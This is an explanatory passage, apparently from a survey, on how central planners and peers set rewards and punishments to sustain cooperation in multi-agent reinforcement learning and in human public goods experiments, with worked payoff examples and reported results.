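| Köster and colleagues, pointless rules | All rewards, including the cost of punishing and being punished | Nothing |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, public sanctions | Game rewards and the loss from being punished | The bonus for punishing with the group, which is only a training signal |
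| Dong and colleagues, similar incentives | Game rewards, in their analysis of how cooperation developed | What givers paid and what the incentives added or took away |
| Tang and colleagues, adaptive punishment | Game rewards | What punishers paid and what targets lost |

The omitted losses can be large. In Tang and colleagues' version of Coin, a full-strength fine takes 1.1 from the punisher and 1.1 from the target, so eleven such fines would cancel nearly all of the reported return of 24.6. Punishment was rare by the end of training, so the final reported return is probably close to the net return. But early in training, when agents still defected often, the group's net return was lower than reported.

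## Are incentives better set by a central planner than by peers?

A planner is a central agent that taxes or subsidizes the others. It does not compete with them, so second-order free riders cannot outcompete it. It still needs a source of funds, and it has to learn which incentives will change the agents' behavior.

### Promises that cost nothing

An incentive costs least when it is a promised payment that never has to be made. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2004) studies an outside party that cannot change the rules of a game, forbid an action or fine anyone. The party can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do, and the agents trust it to pay.

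In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast provider to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. To get them to choose different providers, the outside party promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
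|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one, whatever the other does. They choose different providers, and the outside party pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call a set of promises a k-implementation if it leaves rational agents no choice but the desired outcome and costs at most *k* once they reach it. For a single outcome *z*, the lowest possible price is

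$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \left[\, u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z) \,\right]$$

where $u_i(x_i, z_{-i})$ is what agent *i* would get by switching to $x_i$ while the others stay at *z*. The price is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone, so it is zero exactly when *z* is already an equilibrium.

The high-risk Stag Hunt from Wang and colleagues' gifting experiments shows how useful this can be. A lone hunter gets −10. If an outside party promises 12 to anyone who hunts alone, hunting yields 2 whatever the co-player does, while foraging yields 1. Both agents therefore hunt, and the outside party never has to give out the 12. When the agents could instead give each other gifts, only 19% of learning pairs ended up hunting.

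An outside party has to pay more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent can gain 1 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so the outside party must pay the pair 2 per round, which is all that cooperation adds to their total. Two agents that promise each other slightly more than 1, as in the first section, reach the same outcome, and their payments cancel out. An outside party could also avoid paying anything if it were allowed to fine defectors, since the threat of a fine would be enough.

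Zero-cost promises also require the outside party to observe the agents' actions, and Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when agents hold private information, implementation at zero cost is impossible in general. They also assume that no agent plays a dominated strategy, but a learning agent may play one for a long time before it finds something better.

### Paying agents that are still learning

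*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023, revised March 2026) replaced that assumption with a weaker one, that the agents are no-regret learners. Such a learner can make any mistakes as long as its average loss compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks towards zero. A mediator watches the learners play the same game for *T* rounds and may pay them, but never fine them.

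A fixed total budget *B* is not enough to guarantee that agents leave a bad equilibrium. Agents that ignore the payments lose at most *B* in total, which is close to zero per round over enough rounds, so they can stay in that equilibrium indefinitely and still count as no-regret learners.

Steering is possible if the total budget can grow, even more slowly than *T*, so that the average payment vanishes. The mediator pays each agent a little for playing its part of the target equilibrium and compensates it when others deviate, much like the promise to the lone hunter. In games where everyone moves once and at the same time, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes sixteen times as many rounds.

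In games with several moves, the mediator may see only the moves that agents made and not what they would have done elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, no constant cap on payments per round is then enough for steering, even when the target is the best equilibrium. If the cap can grow with *T*, steering works but is much slower, and halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. All of these guarantees concern equilibria. To hold agents at an outcome that each would gain by leaving, such as mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator would have to keep paying.

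### Which games stay cooperative after the planner leaves

Both of these approaches start from known payoffs. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) instead has a planner learn its incentives. The planner observes the actions of two learners, then raises or lowers each one's reward by up to 3. Like a LIO agent, it differentiates through the learners' next update, but it maximizes the two players' total reward rather than its own.

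Baumann and colleagues used three games in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator pays 4 and being exploited pays 0. In Chicken these payoffs are 3.5 and 2, and in the Stag Hunt they are 2 and 0. The learners started out cooperating 25% of the time and trained for 4,000 episodes with the planner on, then another 4,000 with it off. The table gives the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

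| Game | No planner | With planner | After the planner is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Mutual cooperation survived only in the Stag Hunt, the one game of the three where it is an equilibrium. It vanished almost completely in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs, but the players' total reward fell only from 5.995 to 5.728, because a single defector lowers the total by just 0.5.

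While it was active, the planner in the Prisoner's Dilemma first rewarded cooperation and then, once cooperation was common, punished defection instead. Nobody programmed this switch, which keeps the total incentives smaller for the reasons given in the last section. The amounts the planner handed out fell towards zero as defection became rare.

The planner did less well when it could only move reward from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in the Stag Hunt, but stayed at 98.9% in Chicken. The spread in the Stag Hunt is consistent with seven runs of ten succeeding and three failing. A planner that only redistributes cannot make mutual cooperation better for both players or mutual defection worse for both, and Baumann and colleagues suggest that the Stag Hunt needs a change of this kind.

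The planner also relied on exact knowledge of the learners' expected returns. When it had to estimate those returns from play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken. Cooperation still reached 96.0% in the Stag Hunt, but the planner's incentives averaged 4.89 per round, and the best total payoff in that game is 6.

### Larger games: Escape Room and Cleanup

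MetaGrad, the method in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, extends this approach to neural networks and games with many steps. In Escape Room, its planner could add up to 2 to an agent's reward for each type of action, and the sum of these incentives was subtracted from the planner's score. When two of five agents had to pull the lever, the other three could earn a total of 30 at the door, while the two at the lever lost a total of 2 and needed incentives totaling slightly more than 2. The best net result was therefore just under 26, and MetaGrad reached it. It also reached the best result, about 40, when five of ten agents had to pull the lever. Baumann and colleagues' method became numerically unstable in Escape Room.

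A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed in seven of eight runs, for the same reason as the peers that learned to give by trial and error. The one successful run used the same random seed on which the planner's settings were tuned. In two-agent Cleanup, the agents under this planner competed for apples and hardly cleaned. Under MetaGrad, one agent received incentives to clean while the other harvested, and their total reward came close to that of a single policy trained to control both.

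*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) bases its planner on the Pigovian tax from economics. An externality is an effect of one party's action on others that the party's own reward leaves out. A Pigovian tax, such as a carbon tax, charges the party for harmful externalities, and a matching allowance pays it for beneficial ones. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting lowers the co-player's reward by 2, so the tax on it is 2. A defector then gets −2 against a cooperator and −4 against another defector, while a cooperator gets −1 and −3 in the same cases.

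Hua and colleagues define the externality of agent *i*'s action $a_i$ in state *s* as

$$E_i = Q(s, a^{*}) - Q(s, a^{*}_{-i}, a_i)$$

where *Q* is the expected total reward of all agents, $a^{*}$ is the best joint action, and $a^{*}_{-i}$ is the others' part of it. This measures the group's net loss, which is smaller than the harm to others. For a lone defector it is −2 − (−3) = 1, and a tax of 1 would only make defecting as good as cooperating. Their formula also adds this amount to the agent's reward, whereas a tax would have to subtract it.

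Neither point affects the trained system much, because LOPT does not calculate the externality. Its planner sees the full state and everyone's actions, and sets a tax rate $\theta_i$ and an allowance share $\delta_i$ for each agent:

$$F_i = -\theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j$$

Suppose that in two-agent Escape Room the planner taxes the agent at the door at 15% and gives the proceeds to the agent at the lever. The door agent keeps 8.5 of its reward of 10, and the lever agent ends with −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so both gain. The planner learns the rates that maximize total reward, with a penalty if taxes and allowances do not balance. Hua and colleagues argue that these rates approximate the ideal tax, but their proof leaves out the agents' influence on one another.

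LOPT agents reached the best totals in Escape Room, 9 with two agents and 8 with three, and finished in a single step. LIO agents came close but sometimes went back to defecting. In Cleanup with two agents, Hua and colleagues removed the restriction on turning that Yang and colleagues had imposed. LOPT stayed near the best total on both maps, while LIO failed to learn an efficient division of labour. With five agents on a larger map, LOPT beat ordinary learners and two methods that give agents bonuses, one for influencing others and one for curiosity. Of the five LOPT agents, one cleaned full time, two split their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two harvested and were taxed heavily.

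LOPT's planner learns by an ordinary policy gradient, which mostly failed in the MetaGrad experiments. Hua and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the planner in those experiments lost whatever reward it handed out, while LOPT's planner only moves reward between agents and so has no immediate incentive to stop doing so.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to set income taxes in a game called Gather-Trade-Build. Agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled agents earn more per house. Agents gain utility from after-tax income, with diminishing returns, and lose utility by working. At the start of each of an episode's ten tax years, the planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket. All revenue is divided equally among the agents. The planner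 cannot see anyone's skill.

Productivity is the total number of coins the agents earn. Equality is 1 if all agents have the same number of coins and 0 if one agent has them all. The planner maximized the product of the two, so an economy that earns 800 coins with an equality of 0.7 scores 560, while one that earns 1,000 with an equality of 0.5 scores 500. In other runs, the planner maximized the agents' average utility, giving more weight to agents with low incomes.

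Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with no taxes, a version of the US federal schedule, and the Saez tax, a formula from economic theory based on the income distribution and how strongly income responds to tax rates. In a one-step economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula gives. In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the planner beat the Saez tax by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on weighted utility. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%, according to the study's preprint, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021).

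The Saez formula assumes that agents respond independently of one another, which was not true in this economy. When the planner raised the rate on the second-highest bracket, which only the most skilled builder reached, that agent bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who sold these materials. The agents also learned to concentrate their income in certain years to pay less tax overall. The planner still did better than the alternatives, but the agents had no way to hide income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the results depend on agents having no responses outside the modelled actions.

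Training was unstable because the planner and the agents each kept changing what the other had to learn. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design* that if the two learn at similar speeds, the rules always suit the agents' past behaviour. To stabilise training, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs and taxes gradually and exposed agents to random tax rates before the planner started to learn.

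This recipe did not work in the MetaGrad experiments, which used a smaller map and shorter episodes. A planner of the AI Economist type never beat the US federal schedule for long, even when taxes were introduced gradually. MetaGrad beat both without this gradual introduction. In one MetaGrad run that did include pre-training without taxes, an early gain misled the planner. By episode 1,300 it had taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes were nearly equal, which immediately raised its score. The agents then worked less, and productivity reached its lowest point around episode 8,900. Productivity recovered after the planner changed its rates.

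The study's first preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020), includes an experiment with people recruited online. There, the learned tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez tax and did better on welfare weighted towards low incomes.

### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Zheng and colleagues had to choose what their planner should maximize. The planner in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) maximized votes. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 coins each, all getting the same amount. Players put any number of their coins into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

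Three standard rules served as baselines. If the rich player puts in 5 of its 10 coins and each of the others puts in all 4 of its coins, the fund grows from 17 to 27.2.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Equal shares encourage free riding. The second rule removes the dilemma but preserves the initial inequality. The third rewards effort, but the rich player loses by contributing. Even if it put in all 10 coins, it would get back only 8.8. In the experiments, rich players' contributions under this rule stayed flat.

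Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted in earlier games, then trained a planner to win the votes of these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the planner's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use for a last, paid round.

| Rival | Vote share of the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
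| In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on perfectly selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees paid for each vote they won | 62.4% |

The learned rule paid players roughly in proportion to the share of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. It did not win when the other three players had only 2 coins each, getting 47.4% against the third rule, which is no reliable difference. The rule trained on selfish simulated players did badly with people because it mostly paid the three poorer players, so the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off.

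### Planner or peers?

Hua and colleagues' comparison of LOPT, which uses a central planner, with LIO is the closest to a direct test, and the planner did better. But their planner saw the full state and every action, while LIO agents chose rewards from their own observations. The planner's advantage may therefore be due as much to its extra information as to central control of the incentives.

Planners generally need more information than peers. MetaGrad differentiates through every agent's update, so it needs all the agents' parameters, or good models of them. In simple settings, a payer can do well with much less information. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) analysed a payer that sees only which option a learning agent picks, never the agent's reward. They proved that this payer's average shortfall against a fully informed payer shrinks towards zero. Their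 proof assumes that the agent usually picks the option that is best for it under the offered payments, and the agent in their model does not try to learn about the payer or manipulate it.

A peer already knows how much it gains from its neighbour's actions, while a planner has to find this out. The case for peer incentives is therefore strongest when each agent's cooperation benefits one neighbour who can see it, because that neighbour has both the information and the motive to reward it.

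The case for a planner is strongest when each agent gets only a small share of the benefit. In Dong and colleagues' calculation, an agent pays 1 to add 3 to a public good that everyone shares equally. In a group of four, contributing costs the agent 0.25 after its own share, and each of the others gains 0.75, so any one of them would profit from covering that cost. In a group of ten, the contributor loses 0.7 and each of the others gains only 0.3, so no single peer would cover the loss, although the group would still gain 2. In groups larger than six, several peers would have to share the payment, and each would prefer to leave it to the rest. A planner that counts everyone's reward avoids this problem. It also needs only one incentive per agent, or 100 in a group of 100, while peers that reward each other individually would need 9,900.

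Funding does not clearly favour central planners or peers. Taxes returned in full to the agents need no outside funding, and neither do zero-sum transfers between peers. Baumann and colleagues' planner was most reliable when it could create and destroy reward, which is easy in training but not when the rewards are real money. An outside party that can pay agents but not fine them needs funds for as long as the desired behaviour is not an equilibrium.

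Dependence on one planner is a weakness in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where switching off Baumann and colleagues' planner undid nearly all the cooperation. Peer enforcement can sometimes lose a member without harm, as it did in Phan and colleagues' tests in Harvest, though not in Coin. A planner is also a single target for manipulation. Tacchetti and colleagues note that people may change their behaviour to influence a mechanism if they know it will be trained on that behaviour.

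A planner pursues whatever goal someone gives it. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the ranking of the older tax systems depended on the goal: the Saez tax always beat the US federal schedule on weighted utility, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. They warn in their preprint that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI system. People may accept a goal chosen by vote, but Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could use such a system against a minority. Designers can also judge outcomes instead of writing down a goal. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, scored how well pairs of harvesting agents withstood disruptions, ranked the outcomes by score, and inferred a reward function from the ranking.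 Agents that trained on a mix of this reward and their own reward exhausted the apples less often. The designers still chose the score, which combined consumption, remaining apples, inequality and hunger.

Peers need no agreed goal because each pursues its own reward, but this can lead them to encourage behavior that lowers their total reward. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO agent values its co-player's cooperation at 2, while a planner values it at 1 because it subtracts the co-player's loss. If the co-player instead lost 3 by cooperating, a planner would not encourage cooperation, but a LIO agent that loses almost nothing by giving rewards still would. The pair's total extrinsic reward would then fall by 1 each time the agent succeeded.

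## What do people do when they can reward or punish each other at a cost?

Unlike selfish learners, many people will pay to enforce cooperation. In laboratory experiments, they give up real money to punish free riders they will never meet again. Economists usually study this with the public goods game, which researchers now also run with language models.

### The public goods game

Each of *n* players receives an endowment *y* and decides how much of it, $g_i$, to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Player *i* earns

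$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad a < 1 < na$$

where *a* is what each player gets back for every token that anyone contributes. Because *a* is below 1, a player always earns more by keeping a token. Because *na* is above 1, the group always earns more if the player contributes it.

Many experiments give each of four players 20 tokens and set *a* = 0.4. Each contributed token costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and raises the group's total by 0.6. Suppose the players contribute 20, 20, 10 and 0. The fund holds 50 tokens and pays 0.4 × 50 = 20 to each of them.

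| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Gets from the fund | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The group earns 110 tokens. It would have earned 128 if everyone had contributed everything, and 80 if nobody had contributed.

People usually start out fairly generous and become less so. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve experiments in which players contributed 40% to 60% of their endowment in the first rounds. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing, and many of the others contributed very little.

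*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) reports that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. This is enough to make contributions decline. If every player aimed to give 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, average contributions would fall from 10 tokens in round one to 1.3 in round ten. Selfishness alone does not explain the decline, since selfish players would contribute nothing from the start.

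When players cannot reward or punish each other, a disappointed contributor can respond only by contributing less. *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) points out that this harms everyone in the group, including the other contributors. Rewarding or penalizing a particular player avoids that problem, but somebody has to pay for it.

### Paying to punish free riders

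Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then give each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each and further points cost more, so giving one player all ten cost 30 tokens.

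The students played anonymously, and the order of contributions on the screen changed from round to round, so nobody could build a reputation or find out who had punished them. If all players cared only about their own earnings, nobody would pay to punish, and contributions would be zero whether or not punishment was allowed.

Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds. In other sessions, the experimenters formed new groups at random each round. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

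| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the stable groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it.

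Players in the reshuffled groups still had a small chance of meeting again, so some may have punished free riders to get higher contributions from them later. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions, with six rounds with punishment and six without, in which nobody met the same person twice under the same rules. Players contributed about as much as in the reshuffled groups and punished free riders about as heavily, even in the last round. Punishers in these sessions gained nothing, because any improvement in the target's behaviour benefited other people. Some people will therefore punish free riders themselves, rather than leave it to others as second-order free riders do.

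Fehr and Gächter believe that anger drives people to punish. They asked 33 people who had not taken part how angry they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at a player who contributed 2 tokens while the others contributed between 14 and 18. The median answer was 6. It was 4 when the others had contributed only 3 to 7. These answers about imagined situations are weaker evidence than the punishments themselves, but punishment also rose with the gap in contributions. In the stable groups, a player received about 0.4 more punishment points for every token by which their contribution fell below the others' average.

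In the stable groups, players punished for contributing less than the maximum raised their contribution in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In the reshuffled groups, they did so 78% of the time.

Much of the effect came before anyone had punished. Contributions jumped as soon as the rounds with punishment began and dropped as soon as they ended. Fehr and Gächter note that a model of selfish players who learn only from past payoffs cannot explain these changes. People expected others to punish and adjusted in advance, whereas the reinforcement learners in the earlier sections had to receive fines before they could learn from them. *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* reports that fear of punishment can raise contributions as much as punishment itself.

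### What punishment does to earnings

Higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings. Suppose, in the round above, A, B and C each give D two punishment points. D loses 60% of 40 tokens and ends with 16, and each punisher pays 2. D has a clear reason to change, because D would have earned 28 by contributing all 20 tokens and avoiding punishment. But the group's total falls from 110 to 80, the same as if nobody had contributed.

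The group recovers this loss only if D contributes more afterwards. If D starts contributing everything, the total rises by 12 per round, so the group needs three rounds to earn back the 30 lost tokens. If D stops or the game ends sooner than that, the group would have earned more without punishing.

In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it. Stable groups with punishment were earning more than those without it by round four, but reshuffled groups took until round nine. By the last round, the gain from punishment was about 20% in the stable groups and 10% in the reshuffled ones.

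A longer game gives groups more time to recover their early losses. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe an experiment with fixed groups and 50 rounds in which punishment raised both cooperation and earnings. They add that the rules limited how people could punish, so the results might have differed with richer forms of punishment.

In an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, players chose in every round between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions. Most avoided the sanctions at first, but nearly all eventually moved to the group that had them.

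### Rewards or penalties?

An agent that rewards cooperators has to keep giving up some of its own payoff once everyone cooperates, while a punisher can stop. *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007) tested whether this difference matters for people. In the experiment, 144 students in fixed groups of four played ten ordinary rounds of a public goods game, then ten more in which they could reward each other, penalize each other, do both or do neither, depending on the group.

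Each token a player kept was worth 10 cents, and each token contributed paid 5 cents to every player. In the later rounds, players who could reward or penalize others got six extra tokens to keep or to spend on doing so. Each token spent on a penalty took 10 cents from the target. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 10 cents, so a reward was a zero-sum transfer.

| | Rewards only | Penalties only |
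|---|---|---|
| Share of extra tokens spent on others, first round | 41% | 31% |
| Share of extra tokens spent on others, last round | 3% | 16% |
| Contributions | Above the groups without incentives at first, then falling sharply from round 17 and ending below them | Above half of the endowment throughout |

Players preferred rewards at first but stopped using them sooner than penalties. Groups with penalties kept contributing, but their average contribution over the ten rounds was not reliably higher than that of groups without incentives. The earnings of groups with penalties rose over time but stayed lower than under the other rules. Groups that could use both rewards and penalties contributed and earned the most.

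Players gave fewer rewards over time even though recipients responded to them. In Sefton and colleagues' estimates, a player who received one more token in rewards contributed about one token more in the next round, compared with about a tenth of a token more for each token of penalty. But one token of reward cost the giver 10 cents, and the recipient's extra token returned only 5 cents to the giver. The other two players gained 5 cents each without paying anything. Lupu and Precup's learning agents also stopped giving, although their gifting involved no public good.

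Rewards worked much better in an experiment by Rand and colleagues. Their 192 students played the game from the worked example, also in fixed groups of four, but for 50 rounds and without knowing when it would end. After each round, a player could pay 4 units to give another player 12 or take 12 away, depending on the condition. Each player kept the same ID number throughout, so everyone could see who had contributed what and who had rewarded or punished them.

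Contributions fell in the groups without incentives and stayed high in groups whose players could reward, punish or do both. Players rewarded more and punished less as the game went on. Among the groups that could do both, those more likely to reward good contributors contributed and earned more. Groups more likely to punish low contributors contributed no more or less, and earned slightly less. These are correlations across only ten groups.

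The groups with rewards also earned more money than those with punishment only. Even the lowest-earning group with rewards alone earned more than the highest-earning group with punishment alone. But some of that gap comes from the rules. If all four players reward one another, each pays 12 per round and receives 36, which adds 24 to the 32 that each earns from full contribution. Punishment cannot raise the group's average above 32. When Rand and colleagues measured earnings as a share of the maximum possible under each set of rules, rewards and punishment did equally well.

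Rewards lasted in Rand and colleagues' experiment but faded in Sefton and colleagues', and the two experiments differ in at least two ways that matter. Rand and colleagues tripled the value of a reward, so a player paid 4 to give someone 12, and they let players recognize each other. Exchanging such rewards is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and when two people meet for 50 rounds, each can keep rewarding as long as the other does. Sefton and colleagues' players saw contributions in a new random order every round, so they could not return a favour to the person who had done it. Rand and colleagues stress the lasting identities and cite other experiments in which rewards did little when players could not track each other. But neither experiment separates the effect of identity from that of the larger reward.

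### Punishing people who contribute

Punishment can deter only if the right people receive it. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same experiment run with 1,120 university students in 16 places, from Boston and Zurich to Minsk, Seoul and Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. A player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another, up to ten times per target, and the target did not learn who had punished them.

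Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some places, players punished high contributors as heavily as free riders. Punishment of free riders varied much less from place to place.

Revenge explains part of antisocial punishment. High contributors do most of the punishing, so a punished free rider can guess that a high contributor was responsible. In the pooled data from all 16 places, players who had received more punishment in one round used more antisocial punishment in the next. When each place was analyzed separately, the link was statistically significant in seven. Fehr and Gächter had earlier seen some players punish above-average contributors, and listed revenge as one reason, along with error and the wish to earn more than others.

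Antisocial punishment made punishment less effective at raising cooperation. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative place to 90% in the most cooperative. Where antisocial punishment was more common, contributions were lower and free riders responded less to being punished (the correlation between antisocial punishment and low contributors' response was −0.87). A free rider who expects to lose tokens even after contributing more has little reason to contribute more. In some places, punishment did not raise cooperation at all.

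Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. They chose students of similar age and background in each place, so differences in age or class are unlikely to explain the result. But they studied only one group of students per place, and with 16 places it is hard to separate the effects of different national characteristics.

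Players in an experiment by Rand and colleagues could identify who had punished them, which should make retaliation easier. The researchers expected this to make people more reluctant to punish, but punishment worked about as well as rewards. The participants came from colleges around Boston, where antisocial punishment is rare. Rand and colleagues warn that where it is common, punishment could easily leave groups worse off, even in long games.

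Money can give punishers a bad motive too. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) conclude from nine experiments, some with economic games and some that asked for people's judgments, that punishment by outsiders undermines cooperation when the outsiders profit from punishing. Some of Schmid and colleagues' learning agents, which kept the fines they imposed, likewise learned to fine cooperators. If the enforcer profits from a fine, people may also stop treating it as a sign that they did something wrong.

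### When does punishment raise or lower earnings?

These experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why punishment helped in one and hurt in another. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game together. Groups had 2 to 20 players, games lasted 1 to 30 rounds, and a coin spent on punishment took between 1 and 4 coins from the target. Players could chat or reward each other in only some of the games.

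They tested 360 conditions with 7,100 people recruited online. Each condition with punishment had an otherwise identical one without it. The first wave included 320 conditions, each played once, to cover as many kinds of game as possible. The second included 40 new conditions, each played 8 to 12 times, to check the results.

They measured earnings after all costs of rewarding and punishing, on a scale that allows different games to be compared:

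$$\text{normalized efficiency} = \frac{E - E_{\text{defect}}}{E_{\text{cooperate}} - E_{\text{defect}}}$$

*E* is what the group earned, $E_{\text{defect}}$ is what it would have earned if nobody had ever contributed, and $E_{\text{cooperate}}$ is what it would have earned if everyone had always contributed everything. Both $E_{\text{defect}}$ and $E_{\text{cooperate}}$ assume no rewards or penalties. In the worked example, the group scores (110 − 80)/(128 − 80), or 0.63, before the punishment and 0 after it.

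| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalized efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment reliably raised contributions but lowered earnings on average, though the drop in the second wave was just short of statistical significance. The effect varied widely between games. In the first wave, efficiency rose 43%, from 0.56 to 0.80, in the kind of game where punishment helped most, and fell 44%, from 0.78 to 0.44, where it hurt most. In the second wave, the largest gain was 29% and the largest loss was 44%. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, reports the same overall range.

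The true range is probably narrower, because the largest and smallest of many noisy measurements tend to exaggerate the real differences. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between games account for only 34% to 37% of the variation in the measured effects. They still find more variation than chance alone would produce.

To find out which features matter, the researchers trained a statistical model on the first wave. The model predicted a group's earnings with punishment from the features of the game and the earnings of its twin group without punishment. On the second wave, the model explained about half of the variation. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to make the same predictions. Neither group's average forecast did much better than always guessing the mean, and no individual beat the model.

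Chat mattered most. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the information about whether players could chat, the model's error grew by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature. Punishment worked better when players could talk, perhaps because they could agree on what they expected of each other and whom to punish. Longer games also made punishment more effective, but only if players could chat, so time alone may not make up for the early losses.

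The next most important feature was where the endowment started. In some games it began in each player's private account, and in others it began in the common fund and players could withdraw it. The payoffs are the same in both versions. Starting in the fund made punishment more effective when players could contribute any amount, and less effective when they had to contribute all or nothing. Letting players see what others earned weakened the benefit of longer games with chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players may lose the will to punish when they see non-punishers earning more, or may fear retaliation. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

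Knowing the strength of the penalty hardly improved the predictions of Alsobay and colleagues' model. This is surprising, because Sefton and colleagues mention experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which contributions drifted down slightly when a penalty cost the punisher as much as the target, and rose to nearly 100% when it cost the target three times as much. The findings may not conflict, since the model predicts earnings rather than contributions. A stronger penalty deters more free riding, but it also destroys more earnings each time someone uses it. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that context may matter more than the strength of the penalty, or that their model may have picked up quirks of the first wave.

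In games with punishment, earnings were consistently higher when rewards were also available, in line with Sefton and colleagues' best-performing groups. However, Alsobay and colleagues recruited all their participants from similar online pools, so their results provide little evidence about places where antisocial punishment is common.

### Outside the laboratory

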